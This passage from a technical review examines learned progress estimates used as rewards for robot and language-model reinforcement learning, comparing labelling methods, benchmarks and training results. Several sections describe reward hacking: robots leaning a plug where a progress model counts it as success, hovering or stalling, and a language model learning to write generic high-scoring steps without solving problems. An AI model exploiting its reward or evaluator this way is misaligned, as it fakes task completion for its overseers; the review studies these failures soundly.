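Suppose flattening takes 20% of one recording and 80% of another. Its average share is 50%, so a shirt that has just become flat gets 0.5 in both. Within a stage, the labels still rise with elapsed time. The method also needs new annotations for every task, which *SARM2* (2026) tries to avoid by sorting video segments into 22 classes of basic action that many tasks share.

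Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Actions Contribute Equally*, stop using the clock altogether. They point out that even good demonstrations contain drifting, overshooting and idling, which elapsed-time labels count as progress. Their method, PRIME, works like a route planner:

1. It treats every recorded moment as a place on a map.
2. It links consecutive moments. It also links moments from different recordings if the robot's position is nearly the same and the images look alike.
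3. It measures each link mainly by how far the gripper moves.
4. It finds the shortest route from each moment to a successful ending. Progress is the reduction in the distance left.

If a plug is 10 mm from its final position and the operator's hand drifts, leaving the plug 14 mm away, PRIME records a loss of 4 mm, while an elapsed-time label keeps rising. The map can also count a necessary retreat as progress. If a jammed plug has to come out 5 mm and then go in 8 mm, the distance left is 13 mm before the retreat and 8 mm after it.

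This works only if the map doesn't link the jammed plug directly to a well-aligned one. When a robot tried out the links between recordings, more than 99.4% were physically possible. In the exceptions, the object in the gripper had rotated by less than 3 degrees, which could matter in a tight insertion.

### Comparing with a picture of the goal

*VIP* (2022) estimates progress from a picture of the finished task. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the distance between the lists for the current image and the goal image estimates how far away the goal is. As *LIV* (2023) explains, VIP uses the similarity between the two lists as a potential. Training needs no record of the actions taken, so the network can learn from ordinary videos of people.

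A goal image can show physical details that are hard to put into words. But Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that comparisons with a goal image can be sensitive to the camera angle, the look of the objects and the layout of the scene.

### Asking a general model to sort shuffled frames

A vision-language model can also estimate progress without any training on robots. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames of a video and asked it what percentage of the task was complete in each. When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising percentages whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

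The GVL method therefore shuffles the frames. It takes 30 frames from the video and shows the model the first one as a reference, because a video played backwards can look just as plausible as the original. The model then gives a progress percentage for each shuffled frame in turn, and it can see its earlier answers as it does so. A program puts the percentages back in the original order to produce a progress curve.

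### Before and after: the hop label

Other models look at two images and estimate how much the second advances the task. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, VLAC, in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. Each training label is the time between the two images divided by the time left in the video after the first. In a video of 100 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 60 covers 40 of the remaining 80 frames, so the label is +0.5. The same formula can give very large negative numbers when the later image comes first. For example, going from frame 80 back to frame 20 gives −60/20 = −3.

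*Robo-Dopamine* keeps every label between −1 and 1. People first mark the key moments that divide a demonstration into steps, and each step gets an equal share of the progress scale, however long it took. The label, called a *hop*, depends on the direction:

forward hop = (after − before) / (1 − before)

backward hop = (after − before) / before

| Progress before | Progress after | Calculation | Hop |
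|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.4 | +0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 / 0.8 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | +1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 / 0.8 | −1.00 |

A forward hop is the share of the remaining work that the robot has just done, and a backward hop is the share of the finished work that it has just lost. A program reverses this calculation to turn hops back into progress. If progress is at 0.6, a hop of +0.5 adds half of the remaining 0.4, giving 0.8. A hop of −0.25 then removes a quarter of 0.8, which returns progress to 0.6.

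With this rule, the estimate always stays within the scale. If the model wrongly predicts a hop of +0.9 from 0.6, the estimate rises to 0.96. If the model instead predicted the raw change, a wrong prediction of +0.5 would raise the estimate to 1.1.

Small errors can still build up. Suppose a robot stands still at a progress of 0.5 and the model predicts a hop of +0.02 at every step. After 100 steps, the estimate has risen to 1 − 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.93. *Robo-Dopamine* therefore averages three estimates: one from the latest step, one from comparing the current image with the start, and one from comparing it with the goal. If the last two are correct and each new step begins from the previous average, the same error raises the estimate only to about 0.505.

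### Why a clock can pass the test

The usual test of a progress model is *value-order correlation*, which Ma, Hejna and colleagues introduced with GVL. It ranks the frames of a successful video once by predicted progress and once by time, then measures how well the rankings agree. The result is 1 if they match and −1 if one reverses the other. Only the order matters, so predictions of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 get the same score as 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

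A model that ignores the pictures and only counts frames gets a perfect score, so it can beat an accurate model. Suppose a robot is moving a cup to a shelf, the cup slips, and the robot picks it up again. At six evenly spaced moments, the true progress is 0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A model that predicts these values exactly scores 0.94, while one that only counts frames scores 1. If the cup never slips, both models score 1.

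According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a November 2026 review, most of the models it evaluated follow elapsed time rather than the state of the task when the two diverge. Shuffling the frames removes the most obvious clue to elapsed time, which is their order, but a model trained on elapsed-time labels can still learn what the fourth second of a typical video looks like.

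One way to check whether a model tracks progress or only elapsed time is to play a successful video backwards. Predicted progress should then fall as playback continues. *RoboValue* (2026) includes a test of this kind, and Zhai and colleagues also tested VLAC on reversed videos. On recordings of human hands, a version of VLAC trained without a large set of first-person human videos scored 0.58 on ordinary playback and −0.41 on reversed playback. A correct model would score close to 1 on both. This version apparently tended to rate the second image higher whichever way the video ran. Adding the human videos to the training data changed the scores to 0.05 and 0.48, so the model seems to have started favouring the first image instead. The ordinary test alone would have suggested that the extra data only made the model worse.

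A second way is to pair a video with the wrong instruction. If the robot is lifting a cup and the instruction is to close a drawer, progress should stay flat. VLAC's training includes such mismatched pairs, labeled zero. It also uses a label of zero for pairs of images that differ by less than 1%, which teaches the model not to reward a pause.

A third check is to test the model on failed attempts. Given one example of the task, VLAC scored 0.89 on successful videos and 0.44 on failed ones, using a measure that combines ordinary and reversed playback. The gap shows that the model responds to more than elapsed time. But a failed attempt shouldn't always score low. If a robot works steadily and stops just short of the socket, it has made progress throughout, so its estimated progress should rise and correlate strongly with time.

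### Learning from drops and stalls

Artificial examples can look unlike real failures. A reversed video of a robot lifting a cup shows the gripper carefully lowering it, not the cup falling and rolling away. Labelling whole attempts as successes or failures doesn't help much either, because a failed attempt can keep some of its progress and a successful one can temporarily lose progress.

*Event2Reward* uses events in real attempts. After a cup falls back onto the table, progress is hard to quantify but clearly lower than just before the drop. Annotators mark such events without giving any numbers, and each event limits what the model may predict.

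| Event | What the model should predict |
|---|---|
| The task stalls for a while | About the same progress as before the stall |
| The robot loses progress and recovers it | Less progress during the loss than before it or after the recovery |
| The attempt ends without any further advance | No more progress than at the last advance |
| The robot loses progress and never recovers it | Less progress than before the loss |

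Suppose the model predicts 0.6 just before the robot drops the cup and 0.5 once the robot has picked it up again. The training rule takes the lower of these, 0.5, and subtracts a margin of 0.1, so predictions while the cup is on the table should be at most 0.4. A prediction of 0.7 is 0.3 too high and gets a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, while a prediction of 0.35 gets no penalty. Videos of clean successes still get elapsed-time labels.

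The dataset contains 72,592 real robot attempts, about two-thirds of them failures. Human annotators and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, labelled the events independently. On one group of 8,146 attempts, they agreed on the main type of event 87.6% of the time. Reviewers examined 1,370 attempts with conflicts or missing information and sided with the human in 1,079 cases and the model in 230. An audit of 800 attempts on which both had agreed still led to 26 corrections.

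The researchers trained three versions of a model from the same starting point to see what each kind of label contributed. They checked the predictions on 46 simulated attempts in which the robot lost progress and never recovered it, and measured the range of predictions over 103 attempts.

| Labels in the last phase of training | Event relations satisfied | Average range of predictions within an attempt |
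|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Events only | 58.9% | 0.002 |
| Both | 54.5% | 0.510 |

The model trained only on events satisfied the most relations, but its predictions were all close to zero. If they vary by only 0.002 over a whole attempt, the shaping reward is tiny compared with a reward of 1 for success. Elapsed-time labels keep the predictions spread out, and event labels correct some errors in whether they rise or fall. Policies also learned faster with the model trained on both kinds of label. But that model satisfied only a little over half of the relations, so it often missed a loss of progress.

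### Results on frame order and outcomes

*Robo-Dopamine* compares its reward model with GVL and the smaller version of VLAC on seven datasets of robot and human video. The table gives the average value-order correlation for tests on key moments only, on key moments plus some frames between them, and on frames sampled densely from the whole video.

| Model | Key moments | Some frames between | Dense |
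|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| VLAC (2 billion parameters) | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Robo-Dopamine (8 billion parameters, several cameras) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The difference is very large, but the test conditions favour the new model. It was trained on other recordings from the same seven datasets, and it receives an image of the finished task, whereas GVL normally works from a written instruction.

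GVL did better in some of its own tests, averaging 0.74 on one large collection of robot demonstrations and 0.51 on another. Its median was only 0.12 on 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, or 0.37 when the model was first given one solved example. It averaged −0.01 on DROID, a varied collection of household recordings. Ma, Hejna and colleagues found that many low-scoring DROID videos had poor camera angles or hidden objects, so they suggested that the score can reveal bad data. But the larger VLAC model later scored 0.92 on DROID, after training on part of it. Most of those videos evidently contained enough information to order the frames, so a low score may reflect a weak model as much as a bad video.

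Outcome tests measure whether a model can tell if an attempt worked, which elapsed time alone doesn't show. Chen and colleagues used 36 robot attempts, split evenly among successes, partial successes and failures. VLC, a model trained to rank frames, classified all 12 successes correctly and none of the other 24 attempts, as would be expected of a model whose scores rise in every video. A model that also trained on rewound frames got 27 of the 36 right, and SARM, which combines rewinding with stage labels, got 35.

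*Robo-Dopamine* repeats this test on a larger scale, with 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk. Each task has 20 successes, 20 partial successes and 20 failures, so always giving the same answer would score 33%.

| Model | Correct out of 180 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC (2 billion parameters) | 61 | 33.9% |
| GVL | 67 | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146 | 81.1% |
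| GPT-5 | 151 | 83.9% |
| Robo-Dopamine, one camera | 151 | 83.9% |
| Robo-Dopamine, several cameras | 167 | 92.8% |

The Robo-Dopamine paper attributes the poor results of GVL and VLAC mainly to their reliance on one camera, which can't capture objects behind the robot's hand. That can't be the whole explanation, because Robo-Dopamine's model scored 83.9% with one camera. The paper also attributes the model's lead over GPT-5 to training on progress data, but the model only tied with GPT-5 when it used one camera and took the lead when it used several views.

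The scoring rule may also have contributed. It uses the progress curve to label an attempt a success if the final estimate is above 0.8 and the average over the last third is above 0.6. Otherwise, the attempt is a partial success if the average over the whole attempt is at least 0.4, and a failure if it is lower. Suppose a robot is stuck at 0.3 for 90% of an attempt and then quickly finishes. A perfectly accurate curve averages 0.51 over the last third and 0.37 overall, so the rule labels this success a failure.

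General models such as GPT-5 often mistook near-misses for successes. The published totals don't separate the types of error, but if all 29 of GPT-5's mistakes were of this kind, it misjudged almost half of the 60 partial successes. If the same model also decides when the robot gets its success reward, this type of error matters most, because the robot can learn to produce near-misses every time, as with the plug left leaning against its socket.

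### Accuracy, robustness and usefulness

Zhang and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse in these tests. *Fidelity* is whether the estimates match real progress. *Robustness* is whether they still match it with new tasks, cameras, robots and mistakes. *Downstream utility* is whether they help with a practical job, such as training a policy or choosing good demonstrations.

Fidelity has several parts, including the right order, the right values, attention to the instruction, and recognising when the images don't show enough to judge. A model can do well on one part and badly on another. In tests by Wang, Tang and colleagues on a tight peg insertion, a model called ViVa ordered the stages of the task more accurately than elapsed-time labels did (79.2% against 73.3%), but was much less accurate on small differences in position (40.8% against 70.0%). PRIME scored highest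 on the small differences, at 92.5%, and elapsed-time labels came second.

An inaccurate estimate can still be useful. A model that always predicts half the true progress gives wrong values but still ranks moments perfectly, which may be enough to pick the best of several attempts. An accurate model may be useless for control if it takes several seconds to produce an estimate and the robot has to move several times a second. There is some evidence that frame-order scores predict usefulness. When Ma, Hejna and colleagues used GVL to weight demonstrations for seven real tasks, the resulting policies did worse than ordinary imitation only on the two tasks with the lowest frame-order correlations. This evidence is weak because each task had only ten trials.

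### Repeated steps need memory

In some tasks, progress can't be estimated from the current image alone. Suppose a robot has to drop three identical plugs into a closed box, taking each from a full bin. The camera image is almost the same each time the robot grasps a plug, but true progress might be 1/6, 3/6 and 5/6. A model trained to minimise squared error on single images will predict the average, 0.5, all three times. Using this estimate as a potential can't change which policy is best, but it gives no extra credit for the second and third plugs.

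A short history of images doesn't solve the problem. *Event2Reward* uses the last five images, usually spanning about 0.4 seconds, and an image of the start. Those 0.4 seconds are long enough to see a cup falling but too short to count plugs. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) describes the same difficulty even in familiar procedures, where similar-looking scenes can belong to different stages and a mistake can undo earlier work. Zhang and colleagues recommend an explicit memory that lists which parts of the task the robot has finished, which remain, and which it must redo.

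However, a model with a long history can also estimate progress by counting frames. *RoboValue* cautions that time and progress rise together in successful recordings of repeated steps, so a high score doesn't prove that the model used its history properly. Ordering tests also work poorly for some repetitive tasks, such as wiping or stirring, where the frames may have no single correct order. A better test for the plug task would be to pause the robot for a minute after the second plug. The estimate should stay at two-thirds during the pause, then fall if someone takes a plug out of the box.

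## Robots trained on learned progress

A robot that trains on a progress model's scores can learn to exploit the model's errors, which tests on recordings can't show.

### Robo-Dopamine's main result

In *Robo-Dopamine*, the robot receives a reward of 1 for success plus the discounted change in its estimated progress. The paper reports training policies on 10 simulated tasks and 8 real ones, such as fitting a block with four holes over four pegs, putting a battery into a circuit and switching it on, and capping a pen. Adapting the progress model to each real task took a single demonstration. Training the policy took more human help, because the learning algorithm starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations and lets a person correct unsafe movements during training.

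The table shows average success rates and the number of attempts each method needed to reach 80% of its own final success rate.

| Training method | Simulated success | Simulated attempts | Real success | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Sparse reward | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| Sparse reward plus progress | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

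In simulation, the progress reward cut the number of attempts by about 30% but hardly changed the final success rate. This is expected when shaping does not change the best policy and both versions train for long enough. On the real robots, the progress reward raised the final success rate by 27 percentage points. According to the paper's summary, success reached 95% within 150 attempts, but by the table's definition, the robots with the progress reward had reached only about 76% by then. The robots with the sparse reward took 183 attempts to reach about 54%.

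The comparison on real robots may have changed both the reward and the way success was determined. The progress model determined when the robots trained on progress had succeeded, but the paper doesn't specify how success was determined for the robots trained on the sparse reward. It also doesn't report how much results varied between training runs.

The researchers then tested three of the trained policies with new objects, layouts and backgrounds. Their success rate fell from 97% (58 of 60 trials) to 83% (149 of 180), while policies that only imitated demonstrations fell from 33% (20 of 60) to 15% (27 of 180). The test didn't include a policy trained with a sparse reward, so we can't tell whether the robustness came from the progress reward or from reinforcement learning in general. The first table gives imitation an average success rate of 9.8% over all eight tasks, but succeeding in a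 third of trials on three tasks would make that average at least 12.5%, even if imitation always failed on the other five. The two tables therefore can't describe the same policies.

### Removing the policy-invariant form

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and retrained on three real tasks.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.0% |
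| Progress estimated only from step-by-step changes | 70.0% |
| Progress estimated only by comparison with the start | 65.7% |
| No adaptation to the new task | 63.2% |
| Progress estimated only by comparison with the goal | 62.5% |
| No policy-invariant shaping | 41.3% |

The last row shows by far the largest drop. According to the paper, the robots learned to reach "good-enough" states and then stalled. Their reward was presumably the raw progress difference, which the paper presents as the obvious alternative. Neither the main text nor the appendix specifies whether they still received the reward for success.

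The meaning of the result depends on whether the researchers kept the success reward. In the earlier example, a plug is at progress 0.9 and a failed push loses everything. A robot that receives only raw progress differences should push if its chance of success is above 90%. An extra reward of 1 for success lowers that threshold to 45%. With policy-invariant shaping and the same success reward, any chance is good enough. If the researchers kept the success reward, their result is strong evidence that leaving out the discount factor can badly damage training. If they removed it, the result mainly shows that robots often fail to finish when finishing earns them little reward.

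The 85.0% for the full method is hard to reconcile with the main result, because if all eight tasks average 95.2% and three of them average 85.0%, the other five would have to average 101%. If both figures are correct, they must come from different runs, perhaps with less training for the ablation. Comparing the 41.3% with the 68.0% for the sparse reward therefore does not show that a bad progress reward is worse than none.

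The stalled robots are the closest example in these experiments of a policy raising its progress estimate without doing the task. Confirming this would require evidence that estimated progress rose while independently judged success stayed flat. The paper gives only success rates for these robots, so they may have come close to finishing, or the model may have overestimated their progress.

### When the progress model also decides success

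The system registers success when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so robots can train without constant supervision. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves the best policies for whatever success reward the robot receives, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that this reward is correct. Here the same model produces both the success reward and the shaping, so one mistake can corrupt both.

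Suppose the model scores a plug leaning against its socket at 0.97, high enough to count as success. A robot can lean the plug there in 95% of attempts but seat it properly in only 60%. If a person judges success, leaning earns nothing, and potential-based shaping can't make it the better policy. If the model's score determines success, leaning earns 0.95 on average and proper insertion earns 0.60. Shaping still preserves the optimal policy, but that policy is now to lean the plug. Conversely, if the model scores a properly seated plug at 0.93, too low to count as success, because the gripper blocks the camera, the robot gets no reward for succeeding.

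Averaging three estimates gives some protection. None of them can exceed 1, so the average can reach 0.95 only if all three are at least 0.85. But the same network computes all three from the same current images, so a misleading view can raise them together.

The researchers also offer an optional check. They expect a robot in training to reach situations unlike the model's training data, where the model may give false high scores. In such situations, they observed, progress measured forward from the start (F) and backward from the goal (B) tend to disagree. With M as the average of the two, the check gives a new estimate the weight

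w = exp(−α × ((B − F) / M)²)

and updates progress to

old progress + (w / 2) × (M − old progress + latest estimated change)

When w is near zero, the old progress stays in place. When w is 1, the new value is halfway between M and the old progress plus the latest change. The settings for the simulated runs give α as 20, which leads to these weights for some invented cases:

| Situation | F | B | w |
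|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the task | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Near the end | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| A leaning plug misleads both estimates | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1 |
| The robot drops the plug after reaching 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |

A disagreement of 0.05 blocks the update early in the task but barely matters near the end, where the system declares success. The researchers chose this because they consider accurate guidance most important at the start. The check also can't catch an error that F and B share. In the last row, the check preserves a false high score, because the robot keeps its 0.80 although both estimates indicate that most of the progress has been lost.

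None of the ablations tests this check. The settings for the real robots don't list a value for α, so those robots may have trained without the check.

Some evidence suggests that the progress model can detect failures. In one recorded attempt, a person moved the target board while a trained robot was approaching it. The robot missed, estimated progress fell sharply, and the robot then realigned the block and inserted it. But this is a single attempt chosen for display. In the ablation without adaptation, the success rate was lower, which the researchers attribute to the model occasionally rewarding poor actions and penalising good ones in unfamiliar tasks. Adapting the model to one demonstration reduced this problem, although a successful demonstration contains no examples of near-misses.

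### What other systems reward

Other recent systems also reward progress, but not all of them include a reward for success. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on recorded attempts, using a model that identifies the current subtask and estimates progress within it. *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) trained agents on one task after another, using progress estimates learned from videos of experts.

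| System | Who or what judges success | Progress reward | Do the conditions for policy invariance hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robo-Dopamine* | The progress model | Discounted difference | Only relative to the model's own judgment of success, and the published formula doesn't set the final potential to zero |
| *Event2Reward* | The simulator or a person | Discounted difference, with a final potential of zero | Yes |
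| Müller and Kudenko | The simulator | Discounted difference, with a final potential of zero | Yes |
| Cao and colleagues | No success reward | Raw difference | No |
| Tan and colleagues | No success reward in the formula | Discounted difference | There is no task reward to preserve |

Tan and colleagues cite Ng and colleagues' theorem for policy invariance, but their reward formula contains only the shaping term. The task reward is therefore zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good, so preserving their ranking doesn't help. The agent can learn to finish the task only from the potential left over at the end of an episode, and the theorem requires designers to remove that term.

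The method also keeps training the progress model while the agent learns, pushing its predictions for the agent's own attempts towards zero with high uncertainty. This should make false high scores less common in unfamiliar situations. However, the formula treats the agent's successes and failures alike, so once the agent starts to behave like the experts, its attempts pull the scores down while the expert videos pull them up. The paper reports better results on six simulated tasks than Rank2Reward, a method that learns from the order of video frames. That comparison is between two learned rewards and doesn't test the guarantee.

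A language model can also write the progress function as code. Cao and colleagues describe PRM4RL, which uses generated functions to determine the current subtask and the progress within it from the simulator's state. Müller and Kudenko cite a comparison by Klissarov and colleagues in which rewards written as code matched the true goal better than rewards based on the similarity between a state and a description of the goal. But the code needed a useful symbolic description of the environment, which a robot with only cameras doesn't have. Progress functions written as code can also still fail to produce the intended behavior. In the simulated charger task described earlier, the code rewarded the level of progress at every step, and the robot hovered beside the socket.

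### The same formula with different progress models

*Event2Reward* provides the clearest comparison of progress models in training. It used three models as potentials in the same discounted formula, while the simulator alone determined success. The policies learned small corrections to a pretrained robot policy on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. The table gives average success rates for four groups of ten tasks, with five training runs per task. Robometer is a progress model that also learns from comparisons of whole attempts.

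| Potential | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sparse reward) | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

On the Goal tasks, policies trained with Robometer finished ten points below those trained without a progress reward. Every version has the same optimal policies, so the potential slowed learning without changing which policies are best. Training was limited to 200,000 steps for the first three groups and 1.2 million for LIBERO-10, which left little time to recover from poor guidance.

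Robo-Dopamine's model was about level with the sparse reward on two groups and better on the other two. The ten simulated tasks in Robo-Dopamine are the Goal group, according to its appendix, and the model's final success rate there was also close to that of the sparse reward. But Event2Reward's comparison probably understates what the model can do. Event2Reward used only the model's comparison with the start, which lowered the result by 19 points in Robo-Dopamine's own ablation. It also adapted the model with one demonstration per task, as Robo-Dopamine recommends, while the other two models received an average of 20 recorded attempts per task.

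On real robots, a person judged success, and each policy trained for 30 minutes. The researchers did three training runs per task and tested each policy 20 times. On three insertion tasks, average success was 23.3% with the sparse reward, 37.8% with Robometer and 60.0% with Event2Reward. On three easier tasks, such as stacking bowls, average success was 66.7%, 81.7% and 90.0%, respectively. In a separate test with one run per method, a robot took 15 minutes to reach ten plug insertions in a row with Event2Reward's progress reward and about 45 minutes without it.

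These results are better evidence for learned progress rewards than Robo-Dopamine's real-robot result, because a high score from the progress model couldn't count as success. They don't show that the gap would last, since a robot trained on a sparse reward might catch up after 30 minutes.

### Does a more accurate estimate train a better policy?

Event2Reward also compares progress models trained from the same checkpoint on different labels, using each one to train policies on four LIBERO-10 tasks.

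| Labels in the last phase of training the progress model | Final policy success |
|---|---|
| No progress model (sparse reward) | 27.1% |
| Events only | 17.9% |
| Elapsed time only | 46.1% |
| Elapsed time and comparisons of whole attempts | 46.9% |
| Elapsed time and events | 74.7% |

Results varied widely between runs. The model trained only on events (second row) gave almost the same score to everything, so its shaping rewards were tiny and training should have gone about as well as with the sparse reward. The nine-point gap between the two is therefore probably mostly chance, which gives a rough idea of how much runs varied. The 29-point gain from adding events to elapsed-time labels is much larger. When the researchers kept the same mix of recordings but switched off the event rule, success was 53.0%, so most of the gain seems to come from the rule itself.

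In one recorded failure, the researchers compared 16 moments after the robot had lost progress with a moment before the loss. The model trained only on elapsed time gave a lower score to 2 of the 16 later moments, while the model trained on both elapsed time and event labels gave a lower score to 14. On the same task, policies trained with these models succeeded in 14.8% and 52.8% of trials, respectively, although the second rate varied enormously between runs.

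Training on comparisons of whole attempts didn't help, even though the model picked the successful attempt over the failed one 95% of the time on recordings it had not seen, averaged over ten tasks. A shaping reward depends on how the score changes from one moment to the next, and a model can give a failed attempt a lower score overall without lowering the score at the moment the robot drops the cup.

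Cao and colleagues compared the offline accuracy of four progress models on 50 unfamiliar tasks, then used the models to train policies on two more. Models with smaller average errors led to equal or higher policy success on both tasks. This supports using offline accuracy to decide which models to try first, but four models are too few to establish how reliable a guide it is.

### Learning from recordings and choosing between plans

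The training in that comparison was offline, so each policy learned only from attempts made by an earlier policy. The robot received raw progress differences in blocks of 20 steps, with a discount factor of 0.997 and no separate reward for success. By the calculation above, this reward would discourage a risky last push. However, the robot couldn't try new ways to raise its score during training, so it had less chance to find errors in the progress model than a robot that keeps acting and learning.

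With Grana's progress estimates, the policy inserted a star-shaped piece in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 for the best rival reward. It successfully moved tubes from a box to a rack in 8 of 12 trials, compared with 5 of 12. Each difference is only three trials, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

Cao and colleagues also used estimated progress to decide how strongly a policy should imitate each action. An action gets full weight if a large enough increase in estimated progress follows it, half weight if the change is smaller, and no weight if there is a clear loss. Training never rewards the policy for progress itself, so the policy has no incentive to loop or hover, but a bad estimate can still make it copy the wrong movements.

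They tested this on assembling a model airplane and a model car, tasks that take three to five minutes. In the first round, the policies learned from 20 demonstrations and 12 further attempts that included human corrections. The second round used the same demonstrations and 12 new attempts, all successful.

| Task and round | Ordinary imitation | Weighted by progress |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane, first round | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
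| Car, first round | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Airplane, second round | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Car, second round | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The second round is more informative about progress estimates, because a success test can't be used to separate the good parts of 12 successful attempts from the bad parts. The results of all four comparisons differ in the same direction, but again by two or three trials each.

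The largest improvement came from planning, which required no further training of the policy. In a test on assembling a toy tractor, the policy generated four sequences of actions, each with a short video predicting its result. The robot carried out the sequence whose last predicted image had the highest estimated progress. It planned this way only when progress had stalled or it seemed to have skipped a step. From the same ten starting layouts, the robot completed 9 tractors with planning and 2 without.

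This also optimizes behavior against a progress estimate, but picking the best of four plausible action sequences gives the robot far fewer chances to find an error in the estimate than thousands of training updates would. The test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the progress estimates and how much came from stopping to generate new actions. Testing a robot that chose randomly among the four sequences whenever it got stuck would have helped separate the two.

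## Language models trained on step-by-step progress rewards

A language model can fail to complete a long proof or repair a broken database as often as a robot fails to seat a plug, so its developers face the same choice between a sparse reward and a progress reward. The same terms also apply. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the state as the prompt plus the text written so far, the action as the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy as the language model itself. If the model runs commands or calls other tools, the state also includes anything those have changed, such as files.

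Answers have a limited length, so developers usually set the discount factor γ to 1. The raw progress difference and potential-based shaping then have the same formula, so omitting γ doesn't break the guarantee. Leaving the final potential in the reward still can, and the developers of some systems below do so on purpose.

### Scoring answers and scoring steps

The success test for a maths problem may be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with the correct one. An *outcome reward model* is a learned substitute for this test that scores a finished answer. A *process reward model* scores every step of the working.

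The first large process reward models were trained on many solutions in which people had labelled each step. Human labelling is expensive, so later researchers generated labels automatically. They took a partial solution, had a language model complete it several times, and counted the correct answers. If three of eight completions are correct, the last step of the partial solution gets a score of 0.375. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison in which such labels were often worse than human ones. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that process models trained on automatic labels had so far improved reinforcement learning results by only 1–2% over outcome models.

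### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Most recent training of language-model agents uses *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) or a close relative. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

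Suppose one of eight attempts passes and earns 1. Its advantage is 2.65, and each failure gets −0.38, even one that was one line away from passing. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. At a success rate of 5%, this happens to 66% of groups. At 1%, the rate in the earlier plug example, it happens to 92%. Groups in which every attempt succeeds also contribute nothing. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that the share of groups with identical rewards tended to grow during training, as the model became consistently right or wrong on particular prompts.

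A model can get permanently stuck when every attempt receives the same reward. In a question-answering experiment in *CIGPO* (2026), a model trained with GRPO began to break the required answer format. By step 200, every attempt received the same penalty of −2.0, so all advantages were zero and the model could not learn to recover.

Potential-based shaping doesn't help if the algorithm compares only the totals of whole attempts. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so with a final potential of zero they all receive the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀). Subtracting the group mean removes it. The cancellation that keeps the best policy unchanged also removes any information about which failed attempt came closest to succeeding. To use a progress estimate, a designer has to credit steps individually or count final progress towards the total.

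### Progress as a change in the chance of success

Setlur and colleagues gave each step credit for its progress, defined as the change it makes to the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Suppose one step lowers that chance from 0.60 to 0.55, and a step in another attempt raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. A reward based on the chance after each step would be higher for the first step, even though that step made a right answer less likely. Their definition gives the first step −0.05 and the second +0.20.

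The chance of success depends on who finishes the solution, and the obvious choice, the model in training, adds nothing. The ordinary update already weights each step by Q, the model's chance of success after taking it. Let V be its chance before the step and α the weight on progress. Adding the model's own progress gives

Q + α(Q − V) = (1 + α)Q − αV

Like a potential, V doesn't depend on the step taken, so it can't affect which step training favours. It changes only the size of the average update.

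Setlur and colleagues therefore used a different policy, the *prover*, to finish the solutions. One option is to let the model try K times and count a success if any try is correct. For a step that raises the model's own chance from 0.10 to 0.20, the choice of K makes a large difference:

| Prover | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 tries | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
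| Best of 64 tries | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The strongest prover succeeds from almost any point in a solution, and a very weak one fails from almost any point, so neither prover's success rate separates useful steps from restatements of the question. Provers somewhat weaker than the model in training could still be useful.

The method adds this progress to the outcome reward but credits each step only with its own change. If it also credited a step with all the progress that followed, the changes would add up to the final outcome minus the prover's chance of success before the step, and the prover would again make no difference on average. The method gives extra guidance because the changes no longer cancel this way, but it loses the guarantee that depended on the cancellation.

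In tests on Google's Gemma 2 models, adding step-by-step progress rewards to outcome rewards made training five to six times as sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6%. Those models are now old, but many later systems also reward changes in progress.

### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

A process reward model usually scores how good a step is, not how much progress it makes. Adding up these scores produces a level reward, so longer answers collect more. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that a model trained on summed scores learned to write only general thinking steps, which scored well, without ever solving the problem.

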